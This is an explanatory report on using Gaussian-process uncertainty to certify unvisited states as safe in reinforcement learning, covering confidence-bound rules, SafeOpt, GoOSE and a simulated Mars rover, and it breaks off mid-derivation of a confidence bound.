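# Using Bayesian surrogate uncertainty to decide whether unseen states are safe in reinforcement learning

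## What does an agent need to know before it enters a new state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Safe exploration deals with cases where some results are unacceptable even once. One family of methods assigns each situation, or state, a number that measures how safe it is. The agent measures this number in the states it visits. A surrogate model, which is a statistical model that takes little computation, uses these measurements to predict the number for unvisited states and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The agent enters a new state only if the predicted safety is high enough and the uncertainty is low enough.

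The idea is about a decade old. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) developed it for taking measurements on machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, where some operating points are dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applied it to Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of a process that is expensive to test. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended it to agents that move from place to place. Researchers still build on it. For example, the controller in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) recomputes a surrogate's prediction and uncertainty at every step.

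### A rover on unknown ground

Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated Mars rover modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can drive 20 metres before new instructions reach it from Earth and can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. If the rover attempts a steeper slope, it fails and may be damaged. They built the terrain from real elevation data and divided it into one-metre squares, and the rover can move up, down, left or right from each square. It starts without the elevation data, so it has to judge a square before driving onto it, using only what it has measured so far.

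The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (here, the squares), the actions available in each state, a transition rule that gives the next state for every state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Transition rules can involve chance, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) deals with that case. Turchetta and colleagues assumed a simpler case with finitely many states and a deterministic transition rule that the agent knows. The rover therefore knows that "left" leads to the square on its left, but not whether the move will wreck it.

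The agent's missing knowledge is represented by one unknown function, f, which gives each state s a safety value f(s). A state is safe if f(s) is at or above a threshold h that the designer fixes in advance. For the rover, the danger lies in moving between two squares, so Turchetta and colleagues added an extra state for each move. Its safety value is the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters. They set h to −tan(25°) metres, about −0.47, so a one-metre step may climb at most 47 centimetres. A 30-degree slope climbs 58 centimetres over the same distance, and the difference is a margin for error. Downhill steps have positive safety values, so they always count as safe.

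The same reasoning applies to problems without wheels or slopes. One application Sui and colleagues studied was choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted in patients with spinal cord injuries. The unknown function is the patient's response to a pattern, and the threshold is meant to exclude painful patterns.

Trial and error is not a safe way to learn which new states are dangerous. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, often many times, which is harmless in a video game. In the rover simulation, an agent that chose its moves at random attempted an unsafe one after some exploration, which could have ended a real mission.

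Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning sets a weaker requirement than this. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common approach in which the agent maximises its expected total reward subject to safety constraints. If the constraint only limits average cost, it can allow disasters. For example, if a wreck has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average of 0.01 per run, a rover that destroys itself in one run out of 200 is within the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expected-cost safety and safety during training as separate requirements that call for different algorithms. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that safe exploration requires every policy the agent follows during training to be safe,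 not just the final one.

### Two assumptions that the agent cannot do without

The rover has to judge whether ground is safe without any data on that ground. Sui and colleagues call this task hopeless without assumptions about the function, and they make two such assumptions.

The agent needs a safe seed, a set of states that the designer knows to be safe before learning starts. Without one, even the first measurement could be unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues require that the agent can travel between any two states of the seed without leaving it, so a single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself. Their rover began on a fairly flat part of the map.

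The other assumption, called regularity, is that nearby states have similar safety values. If safety could change abruptly anywhere, the agent could learn nothing about one state from a measurement in the next, and Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety function as an example where safe exploration is impossible. Regularity is often plausible. Terrain rarely rises ten metres over a horizontal distance of one metre. Similar therapies tend to have related effects, so a physician can start close to a treatment that patients tolerate and gradually try less similar ones.

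A limit on how fast the safety value can change is a crude form of regularity, but it already lets an agent judge some unseen states. Suppose the safety value at position 0 is exactly 1, the safety threshold h is 0, and the value cannot change by more than 2 per unit of distance. Then every state within 0.5 of position 0 is certainly safe. However, this reasoning requires a hard limit on the steepness of an unknown function, as well as exact measurements, which rovers do not get. It also treats the worst case the limit allows as the likely one. A probabilistic form of regularity can handle noise and makes fuller use of the data.

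Both assumptions come from outside the agent's experience. The agent would have to enter the seed to test it. It can check regularity among the states it has visited, but it needs to judge states it has not visited.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) turns an assumption of regularity into probabilities. It can be pictured as a huge collection of curves, each a candidate for the true safety function, with smooth curves common and jagged ones rare. Each measurement eliminates the curves that disagree with it. At a state the agent has not visited, the average height of the remaining curves is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), gives much the same picture and adds that eliminating curves would be an impractical way to compute the answer, which algebra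 produces directly.

Formally, a GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of states are jointly Gaussian. Two things specify it completely: a mean function, which authors usually set to zero for convenience, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at states x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, which for states on a line is

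k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here v is the prior variance, the variance of the safety value at any state before the agent has taken a measurement. The length scale ℓ sets how fast the correlation fades with distance. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between two states is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues modelled the terrain heights with a GP. They used a Matérn kernel (a relative of the squared exponential that allows rougher functions), a length scale of 14.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres. A GP on heights implies a GP on height differences, which are the safety values of the moves.

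Now suppose the agent has taken n measurements at states x₁, …, xₙ. Each reading is the true safety value plus random noise, which the model takes to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance σₙ². The posterior, meaning the distribution that remains once the data are in, is again a GP. For a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance at any state x are

μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

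The symbols are as follows:

- y is the column of the n readings.
- kₓ is the column of kernel values between x and each of the measured states, and kₓᵀ is the same column written as a row.
- K is the n × n table of kernel values between the measured states themselves.
- I is the identity matrix, so that σₙ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the readings. Readings from states that correlate strongly with x tend to get more weight, and the inverse matrix corrects for noise and for redundancy among the readings. The posterior variance σ²(x) is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a term for how much the readings reduce uncertainty about x. Its square root σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation.

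### One measurement, worked through

Suppose the states are positions on a line. The kernel is the squared exponential with ℓ = 1 and v = 1, the prior mean is 0, the noise variance is 0.01, and the threshold is h = 0. Before any measurement, the safety value at every position has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each position has an even chance of being unsafe under the model. The agent therefore has to start at a safe seed. Let the seed be position 0, and let the first measurement there be 1.

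With a single reading, the matrix K + σₙ²I is just the number 1.01, so μ(x) = k(x, 0) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01. At a distance of 0.3, the kernel value is exp(−0.045) ≈ 0.956, which gives μ ≈ 0.95 and σ² ≈ 0.095, so σ ≈ 0.31. At a distance of 0.5, the kernel value is exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.882, which gives μ ≈ 0.87 and σ ≈ 0.48.

| Distance from the reading | Kernel value | μ after a reading of 1 | μ after a reading of −1 | σ in both cases |
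|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

In the table, the prediction falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 between distance 0 and distance 0.3, while the standard deviation triples. Close to a measurement, the mean falls roughly with the square of the distance, but the uncertainty, once it exceeds the noise, rises roughly in proportion to the distance. An agent that used only the mean would therefore judge a nearby state to be almost as good as its current one. By distance 3, the measurement has no practical effect and the model returns to its prior.

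The σ values in the last column do not depend on the reading. Had the agent measured −1, every prediction would have changed sign but every σ would have stayed the same, because y appears in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ². *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of Garnett's textbook on Bayesian optimisation, explains that a measurement reduces the uncertainty at another point by a factor that depends on the correlation between the two, not on the value observed. Even a reading of 5, which is extremely improbable under this prior, would leave σ at 0.48 at a distance of 0.5, although one might expect such a surprise to reduce confidence in the model. In *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, Tracey and Wolpert (2018) consider this a drawback of GPs and therefore prefer the heavier-tailed Student's-t process, whose variance does depend on the readings.

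The kernel, by contrast, strongly affects σ. If the reading stays at 1 and only the length scale changes, the prediction at a distance of 0.3 is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.80 for ℓ = 0.3, and 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.14 for ℓ = 3. The same reading can therefore support near-ignorance or near-certainty, depending on a length scale that somebody had to choose or estimate. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of choosing a kernel and the assumption of Gaussian noise among the basic limitations of GP regression.

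### Uncertainty that data remove, and noise that they do not

σ(x) measures uncertainty about the safety value itself. It says nothing about how far a future reading might stray from that value. To predict a reading, one adds the noise variance and obtains σ²(x) + σₙ². For safety the first quantity is normally the relevant one, because a steep slope damages the rover and a bad reading of a gentle slope does not.

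More data reduces uncertainty about the safety value much more than uncertainty about the next reading. Suppose the agent stays at position 0 and measures a hundred times instead of once. The standard deviation of the safety value there falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The standard deviation of the next reading falls only from 0.14 to 0.10, and it cannot fall further because more measurements don't reduce the instrument's noise.

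Repeating the reading at position 0 does little to reduce uncertainty at nearby positions, though. After a hundred readings there, σ at a distance of 0.5 is still 0.47, compared with 0.48 after the first. The remaining uncertainty is about how the function behaves between the two points, and more readings at position 0 can't remove it. A single additional reading at position 0.3 would reduce σ at 0.5 to 0.17, but the agent would have to enter position 0.3 to take it.

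## How does predictive uncertainty become a verdict of safe or unsafe?

The surrogate gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state, and a decision rule uses these two numbers to classify the state as safe or unsafe. Different rules can classify states very differently after the same measurement.

The most common rule uses the lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of the safety value. The designer picks a width multiplier b, and the agent admits a state x if

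μ(x) − bσ(x) ≥ h.

A state counts as safe if its predicted safety value is at least b standard deviations above the threshold. The less the prediction exceeds the threshold, the smaller its standard deviation must be, as Schillinger explains in a dissertation that applies the rule to combustion engines.

In the running example, the first measurement was 1 at position 0 and the threshold is 0. With b = 2, the position at distance 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.95 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.33 and passes. At distance 0.5 the bound is just below 0, so the agent stays out. To find where the boundary lies, put the formulas for μ and σ into the rule and square both sides. The agent may enter a position if its kernel value k satisfies

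k² (1/1.01² + b²/1.01) ≥ b².

For b = 2 this requires k² to be at least 0.81, which holds up to a distance of 0.46.

### A limit on the probability of being unsafe

A designer may prefer to set a limit α on the probability that a state is unsafe. Under a GP, the safety value at a single state is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the probability that it lies below the threshold h is Φ((h − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The agent classifies the state as safe if this probability is at most α.

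The condition Φ((h − μ)/σ) ≤ α is equivalent to the lower-bound rule μ − bσ ≥ h with b = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), so each α has exactly one matching b.

| Width multiplier b | Highest admitted probability of being unsafe | Distance certified after a reading of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | unlimited |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.46 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.31 |

A Gaussian value falls outside the interval μ ± 2σ about 5% of the time, but half of those misses are on the high side and harmless, so b = 2 corresponds to a 2.3% chance of falling below the lower bound. With b = 0 the agent uses only the mean. In the example the mean is positive everywhere, so after a single reading the agent would classify the whole line as safe, including positions about which that reading gives almost no information. Schillinger lists both 99% and 50% as typical values for the required probability of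 safety, which correspond to b = 2.33 and b = 0.

Some papers treat high values as dangerous. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) computes the probability that a safety-related quantity stays below a critical value, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* calls a state unsafe if its value is above the threshold. The pessimistic estimate is then μ + bσ, and the rule is otherwise unchanged.

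The two forms are equivalent only for a single state with a Gaussian prediction. A Student's t prediction needs a different multiplier for the same α. With several states, the chance that at least one is unsafe grows. For example, the positions 0.46 to the left and right of the first measurement each have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and the chance that at least one of them is unsafe is about 4.6%. They are rarely both unsafe, because a curve that passes near 1 in the middle and falls steeply on one side usually rises on the other.

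A machine passes through infinitely many states when its settings change continuously. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) gives the example of an engine controller adjusting engine speed and rail pressure. The probability that a whole path is safe has no closed-form expression, so it has to be approximated or bounded. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) sets a limit for each path instead of each state. To keep the total failure probability over N paths at or below δ, it limits each path to δ/N, so a total of 5% over 100 paths allows 0.05% for each. The result assumes that the surrogate's intervals contain the true value exactly as often as a Gaussian distribution implies.

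### Safe, unsafe and undecided

A state that fails the test is not necessarily dangerous. The agent may simply know too little about it. The upper confidence bound, μ + bσ, separates the two cases:

- If μ − bσ ≥ h, the state is safe.
- If μ + bσ < h, the state is unsafe.
- Otherwise the interval straddles the threshold and the state is undecided.

The agent avoids both unsafe and undecided states, but further measurements may show that an undecided state is safe. After the first reading of 1, with b = 2, every position beyond 0.46 is undecided and none is classified as unsafe.

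An agent can also classify a state as unsafe without entering it. Suppose it moves to position 0.4, which is already certified safe, and takes readings until it has a hundred at each of positions 0 and 0.4. The readings average 1 at position 0 and 0.2 at position 0.4. These averages indicate that the safety value is falling, and the GP predicts that it keeps falling for some distance beyond 0.4. With b = 2, the agent now classifies positions to the right of 0 as safe up to about 0.47, undecided between 0.47 and 0.57, and unsafe between 0.57 and 1.07. Positions beyond 1.07 are undecided again because the data provide too little information about them.

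*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an algorithm that uses this distinction to take fewer measurements. GoOSE works alongside a learning algorithm that ignores safety. The learning algorithm proposes a state, and GoOSE allows it if the pessimistic estimate meets the safety threshold. If not, GoOSE gathers data in certified states until it can either admit the proposed state or rule it out. It rules the state out when even the optimistic estimate, reduced by a small tolerance ε for measurement error, falls below the threshold. The learning algorithm must then propose another state.

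A verdict can also depend on earlier intervals. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, judges a state by the overlap of all the intervals computed for it so far, so the lower bound can rise but never fall. In the running example, with b = 2, position 0.4 has the interval 0.12 to 1.70 after the first reading. If a reading there then gives 0.1, the new interval is −0.05 to 0.34. That interval alone would make the state undecided, with a 6% chance of being unsafe, but the overlap is 0.12 to 0.34, so the state stays certified. This is sound if all the intervals contain the true value, as SafeOpt's guarantees assume. If the earlier interval was wrong, the agent has ignored evidence that the state may be unsafe.

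### Extending safety from a known state

SafeOpt combines the GP with a hard limit on steepness like the one in the previous section. The limit is called a Lipschitz constant, L: the safety values of two states never differ by more than L times the distance d between them. If x is already certified and ℓ(x) is its lower confidence bound, the agent may also admit x′ if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

With b = 2, the lower bound at position 0 after the first reading is 0.79. If L = 2, the safety value can't reach 0 within 0.79/2 ≈ 0.40 of that position, compared with 0.5 when the measurement was exact. Each newly certified position has its own lower bound, which can extend the set further. For example, position 0.25 has a lower bound of 0.43, which certifies positions up to about 0.47. After that, the set stops growing until the agent takes another measurement.

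GoOSE repeats this expansion until nothing changes, whereas the earlier algorithm for the rover expands only one step per measurement. For a chain of m states in which each can be used to certify the next, the earlier algorithm needs m − 1 rounds and GoOSE needs one.

The weak point of the Lipschitz rule is that the designer has to choose L. With L = 1 instead of 2, the first reading would certify positions up to 0.79 away, and the GP gives the farthest of them about a 15% chance of being unsafe. With L = 4, the reading by itself would certify only positions within 0.20. The GP doesn't provide a natural value for L either. Under the running example's prior, the slope at any position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so slopes steeper than 2 occur at about 5% of positions and no finite L is certain to hold. Sui and colleagues estimated L for their simulations from the slopes of random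 functions drawn from the GP. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most methods that use regularity for adding a critical setting of this kind, and works directly from the GP posterior.

Sui and colleagues had already offered a way around this problem, a variant of SafeOpt that also admits a state if its own lower confidence bound is above the threshold, regardless of L. They proved a version of their guarantee for this variant, though with a worse bound on the number of measurements needed. They add that in practice L can be set to infinity and states certified by the GP interval alone. Turchetta and colleagues followed this advice in the rover simulation, certifying moves by the intervals and using L only to find places where a measurement might enlarge the certified set.

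In GoOSE's theory, the distance between two states depends on how weakly the kernel correlates them, and L is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how rough the function is under that kernel. L is then no longer a separate setting, but someone still has to supply the bound.

### What a variance cap misses

Another way to combine the two numbers is to test them separately. The agent admits a state if the predicted safety value is good enough and the variance is small enough:

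μ(x) ≥ h and σ²(x) ≤ c.

The cap c is a fixed number, as in a Student's t method discussed later in the report. The rule seems to express "good enough and certain enough" directly, and it works well after the first reading of 1. With c = 0.1, it admits positions up to 0.31 away, much like the lower bound with b = 3, and the farthest of them has about a 0.14% chance of being unsafe.

If the reading is 0.2 instead, the variance stays the same, so the cap admits the same positions. But the mean at the farthest one falls from 0.94 to 0.19, while the standard deviation is still 0.32. The surrogate gives this position about a 28% chance of being unsafe, and the cap still lets the agent enter. Under the lower-bound rule with b = 2, even the measured position, 0, narrowly fails, because 0.198 − 2 × 0.0995 is slightly below 0. The agent may stay there only because that position belongs to the safe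 seed, which the designer vouched for.

The variance cap is flawed because it allows the same uncertainty whether the prediction is far above the threshold or just above it. At the extreme, a state whose mean equals h passes the mean test with a 50% chance of being unsafe. The cap can also be too strict. After a reading of 5, the mean at distance 0.5 is 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.48, which is nine standard deviations above the threshold. The agent must still stay out because the variance of 0.23 exceeds the cap.

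A designer can prevent the dangerous admissions by also requiring the mean to exceed the threshold by a margin. If the cap is 0.1 and the margin is at least 0.63, every admitted state also passes the lower-bound rule with b = 2, but the cap still causes needless refusals.

Those refusals can still be useful, though. After a reading of 5, the lower-bound rule with b = 2 certifies positions as far as 1.40 away, where the correlation with the measured position is only 0.37. A reading that extreme also strongly suggests that the prior is wrong, and a cap limits how far the agent relies on the kernel in such cases. An agent can get this protection without the 28% risk by applying both the cap and the lower-bound rule.

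### Rules for choosing experiments

Two studies from 2015 introduced these rules, and neither was about an agent moving around. In one, Schreiter and colleagues wanted to model machines accurately from few measurements. They used one GP to predict the machine's output and another to estimate the probability that a setting was safe. They took each new measurement where the output was most uncertain, considering only settings whose probability of safety was high enough. They tested the method on holding up an inverted pendulum.

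The safety value itself often has to be constructed. Schillinger gives a formula for a temperature z with a permitted range from z_min to z_max:

(z − z_max) / (z_min − z_max).

The safety value is 1 at the bottom of the temperature range, 0 at the upper limit and negative above it. If the range is 20 to 120 degrees, a temperature of 100 gives 0.2. When several quantities have limits, the overall safety value can be the lowest of their individual values.

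A dangerous setting may produce no measurement, for example because the engine stalls. Schreiter and colleagues therefore designed their safety model to learn from safe or unsafe labels as well as measured values. Schillinger found that an unsafe label can give the model too little information. The label indicates that the safety value is negative but not how negative, so the model may still classify a point right beside the failure as safe. In an artificial example, the algorithm chose five unsafe points close together before it found a safe one. In later applications, Schillinger used ordinary GP regression instead, and in one of them recorded each unsafe result as a fixed negative number such as −0.1.

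SafeOpt looks for the best option rather than an accurate model. Among the options already certified as safe, it considers those that might be the best and those that, if measured, might allow it to certify more. It picks the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound and has no safety rule.

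The simulations used 100 random functions drawn from the same GP that the algorithms assumed. SafeOpt very rarely sampled a value below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so a number of times. Because the functions matched the model, this result confirms the mathematics under ideal conditions but gives little evidence of how SafeOpt performs with a wrong kernel. The two applications with real data are more informative. One used film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four all stayed above it. The other used muscle responses to 351 spinal stimulations, recorded in rats. GP-UCB soon chose a configuration below the threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable configurations with very few violations.

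Sui and colleagues call their problem a bandit setting, meaning the algorithm can choose any option at any time and its choice doesn't change what is available next. An engine on a test bench is close to this. In Schillinger's experiments, the engine returns to a known safe point after each measurement, and the algorithm checks both the next setting and the path to it. A rover has no such reset and must cross every square between two measurements, so a safe square is of little use if the only ways out of it are dangerous.

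### Two kinds of mistake

An agent can admit a state that is unsafe or refuse one that is safe. A larger width multiplier b makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Raising b from 2 to 3 lowers the highest admitted risk from 2.3% to 0.13%, but it also excludes every position between 0.31 and 0.46, each of which has at least a 97.7% probability of being safe under the surrogate.

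One way to set the limit is to compare how bad the two mistakes are. Suppose that entering an unsafe state incurs a loss C and refusing a safe one incurs a loss c. Admitting the state has the lower expected loss if its probability of being unsafe is below c/(C + c). A limit of 2.3% is then appropriate if entering an unsafe state is about 43 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and b = 3 corresponds to a ratio of about 740. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* also notes, without this formula, that the required probability of safety can be lower if a violation only causes a delay, and should be higher if it could badly damage the system.

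This calculation treats each decision as final, but an agent that wrongly rejects a safe state can still reverse that decision, since later data may show that the state is safe. A rover wrecked by entering an unsafe state can't collect more data. In the Mars simulation, the rover avoided some safe moves near a crater, and Turchetta and colleagues explain that the GP would have needed more data to certify them.

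However, if a wide enough strip of dangerous states separates a safe region from the safe seed, no measurement on the near side will ever let the algorithm certify that region. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt's result with the best option that an algorithm could reach from the seed by certifying one state after another, rather than promising that SafeOpt finds the best option overall.

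## How wide must the confidence interval be for the verdict to hold?

The 2.3% limit on risk at b = 2 applies to one state at one moment, but an exploring agent enters many. If it enters 100 states that each barely pass the test, and the prediction errors are independent, the chance that at least one state is unsafe is 90%. Errors in neighbouring states tend to occur together, so the true probability is lower, but it still rises with every new state. Turchetta and colleagues describe a "probability budget" for failure that shrinks with each step beyond the known safe set.

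The agent also decides where to go, and when, from noisy data. If it keeps measuring the same position, the average reading will eventually be more than two of its own standard deviations from the true value, and the same is true for any other fixed number. An agent that enters a nearby state as soon as the test passes is therefore more likely to act when the readings happen to be too high.

Safe exploration needs a stronger statement that covers every state and every time at once:

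P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ bₜσₜ(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here μₜ and σₜ are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation at step t, bₜ is a width multiplier that may grow as data come in, and δ is the probability of failure over the whole run. This bound is uniform because it covers all states and steps at once, whereas a pointwise bound covers a single state at a single step. If a uniform bound holds, every lower confidence bound lies at or below the true safety value, so every certified state is safe, however the agent chose it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that the posterior variance is only a pointwise measure of uncertainty. A uniform bound therefore requires a proof of how large bₜ must be.

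### If the safety function is a draw from the prior

The easiest case to prove is the Bayesian one, in which the safety function is itself a random draw from the GP that the agent uses as its prior. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give a short proof for a finite number of states N:

1. Given the data so far, the safety value at any state is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that it lies outside μ ± bσ is at most exp(−b²/2).
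2. The chance that this happens at one or more of the N states is at most the sum of the individual chances, N · exp(−b²/2).
3. The designer divides δ among the time steps, giving step t a share of 6δ/(π²t²). These shares add up to δ over an unlimited run.
4. Setting N · exp(−b²/2) equal to the share for step t gives bₜ² = 2 ln(Nπ²t²/(6δ)).

For 100 states and δ = 0.05, the multiplier b is 4.0 at the first step and 5.9 at step 100. It grows slowly with the number of states, N, because N appears inside a logarithm. The Mars map has about 8,400 squares and 33,000 possible moves between them, and covering all these moves at step 100 requires b = 6.8.

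A line contains infinitely many positions, so this sum would be infinite. Srinivas and colleagues instead apply the argument to a grid that becomes finer over time, and use the smoothness of the function to cover the gaps. Their proof requires very steep slopes to be very improbable under the prior. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition, but the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel doesn't, because its curves are too jagged to have a slope anywhere.

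### If the safety function is fixed

The Bayesian guarantee averages over all the terrains that the prior could produce, but a rover explores one fixed terrain. An agent with δ = 5% could fail every time on 5% of the possible terrains and never on the others, and still satisfy the guarantee. A designer who cares about one terrain may want a frequentist guarantee, which treats the safety function as fixed but unknown and only the measurement noise as random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that safety-critical control needs a frequentist guarantee because its methods have to work for every function consistent with the data.

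Such a guarantee still needs a regularity assumption, so the theorems set a limit B on the function's RKHS norm, the measure of roughness used in GoOSE's theory (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space). For a function built by adding up copies of the kernel centred on different states, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

In the running example, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. The norm rises when the function has to change quickly. Suppose the safety value is 1 at position 0 and falls to 0 at distance d. The smoothest function that does this has norm 1/√(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value at distance d.

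| Distance over which safety falls from 1 to 0 | Smallest possible norm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 |

A designer who chooses B = 2 assumes that the safety value cannot fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.5. With a prior variance of 1, B also restricts every safety value to between −B and B, so B = 1 is a strong assumption.

Neither the fixed-function guarantee nor the Bayesian one includes the other, even though both theorems use the same kernel and the same formulas for μ and σ. Srinivas and colleagues note that a random draw from a GP with one of the usual kernels has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1. The norm is infinite because the draw is a sum of infinitely many independent random components, each of which adds 1 to the squared norm on average. Draws from the prior are therefore too rough for the fixed-function theorem, which needs a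 finite B.

### How much the readings reveal

The fixed-function bounds also depend on how much the agent has learned. The information gain from a set of readings is

½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²),

where det is the determinant, and K and σₙ² have the same meaning as in the GP formulas. It measures how much the readings reduce uncertainty about the function.

In the running example, one reading has an information gain of 2.31. Two readings far apart have a gain of 4.62, about the same as the 4.61 from a hundred readings at one position.

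The maximum information gain γₜ is the largest gain that any t readings could give. It is very hard to compute exactly, but Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring the most uncertain state achieves at least 63% of it. Dividing the gain from that method by 0.63 therefore gives an upper limit on γₜ. They also show that for the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γₜ grows no faster than (ln t)ᵈ⁺¹. Rougher kernels allow faster growth because each reading gives less information about the surrounding states.

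The multiplier grows with the information gain, but the confidence interval usually still narrows as the agent learns more, because σ usually shrinks faster than the multiplier grows. After a hundred readings at position 0, σ there is a tenth of what it was after the first, while the multiplier in the best of the bounds below has risen by only 15%.

### The first bound gives a multiplier of 1,150

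Srinivas and colleagues also proved the first bound of this type for a fixed function. Turchetta and colleagues adopted it for the rover's algorithm, SafeMDP:

b² = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ).

In this formula, B is an upper bound on the squared norm, and the noise is assumed never to exceed a known size. If B = 1, γₜ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, then ln(t/δ) is 7.6 and its cube is 439, so b² is about 1.32 million and b is about 1,150. The roughness assumption, which enters through B, contributes only 2 of the 1.32 million.

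An agent with this multiplier could not explore. After the first reading of 1 in the running example, position 0 passes the test only if b is below 10. With b = 1,150, the agent would need about 13,000 readings averaging 1 to certify its current position, even if b stopped growing.

The bound is so loose because Srinivas and colleagues used it to study how quickly an optimiser's accumulated losses grow, and a constant factor of 300 doesn't affect a growth rate. The factor matters a great deal, however, when an agent has to compare μ − bσ with a threshold.

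### Separating roughness from noise

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much tighter bound:

b = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B now limits the norm itself. The noise no longer needs a maximum size but only has to be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation R. The factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm are gone. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) says that this work improved the guarantees for optimisation only by logarithmic factors. In a safety test, however, those factors and the constants can determine whether the agent explores at all.

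The proof shows why the multiplier is a sum of two terms. The surrogate's prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, and each reading is a true value plus noise, so the prediction error splits into two parts.

The first part is the error that would remain if the readings had no noise. It comes from how the function varies between the measured states, and it is at most Bσ(x).

The second part comes from the noise. If ε is the column of noise values and λ is the noise variance assumed in the GP formulas, this part is at most

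(σ(x)/√λ) · √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε).

The second square root does not depend on x, so bounding it bounds the error at every state at once, even if there are infinitely many. The proof therefore does not require a grid or a count of the states.

The limit on that number must also hold at all times, even though the agent's choice of each state depends on earlier noise. A self-normalised concentration inequality provides such a limit. It compares the accumulated noise with a quantity computed from the same visited states, so both grow together. The inequality is valid because the next noise value averages zero whatever the agent has seen and wherever it has decided to go. Earlier versions contained a term that grew with the number of features in the model, which made them useless for kernels that correspond to infinitely many features, such as the squared exponential. Chowdhury and Gopalan introduced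 a version without that term.

### Computing the multiplier from the data

The formula still contains γₜ₋₁, the most that any set of readings could have revealed. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe observed that a controller needs its interval only after the data have arrived, and it can then use the information gain of the readings it actually has. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give the cleanest form of the resulting bound:

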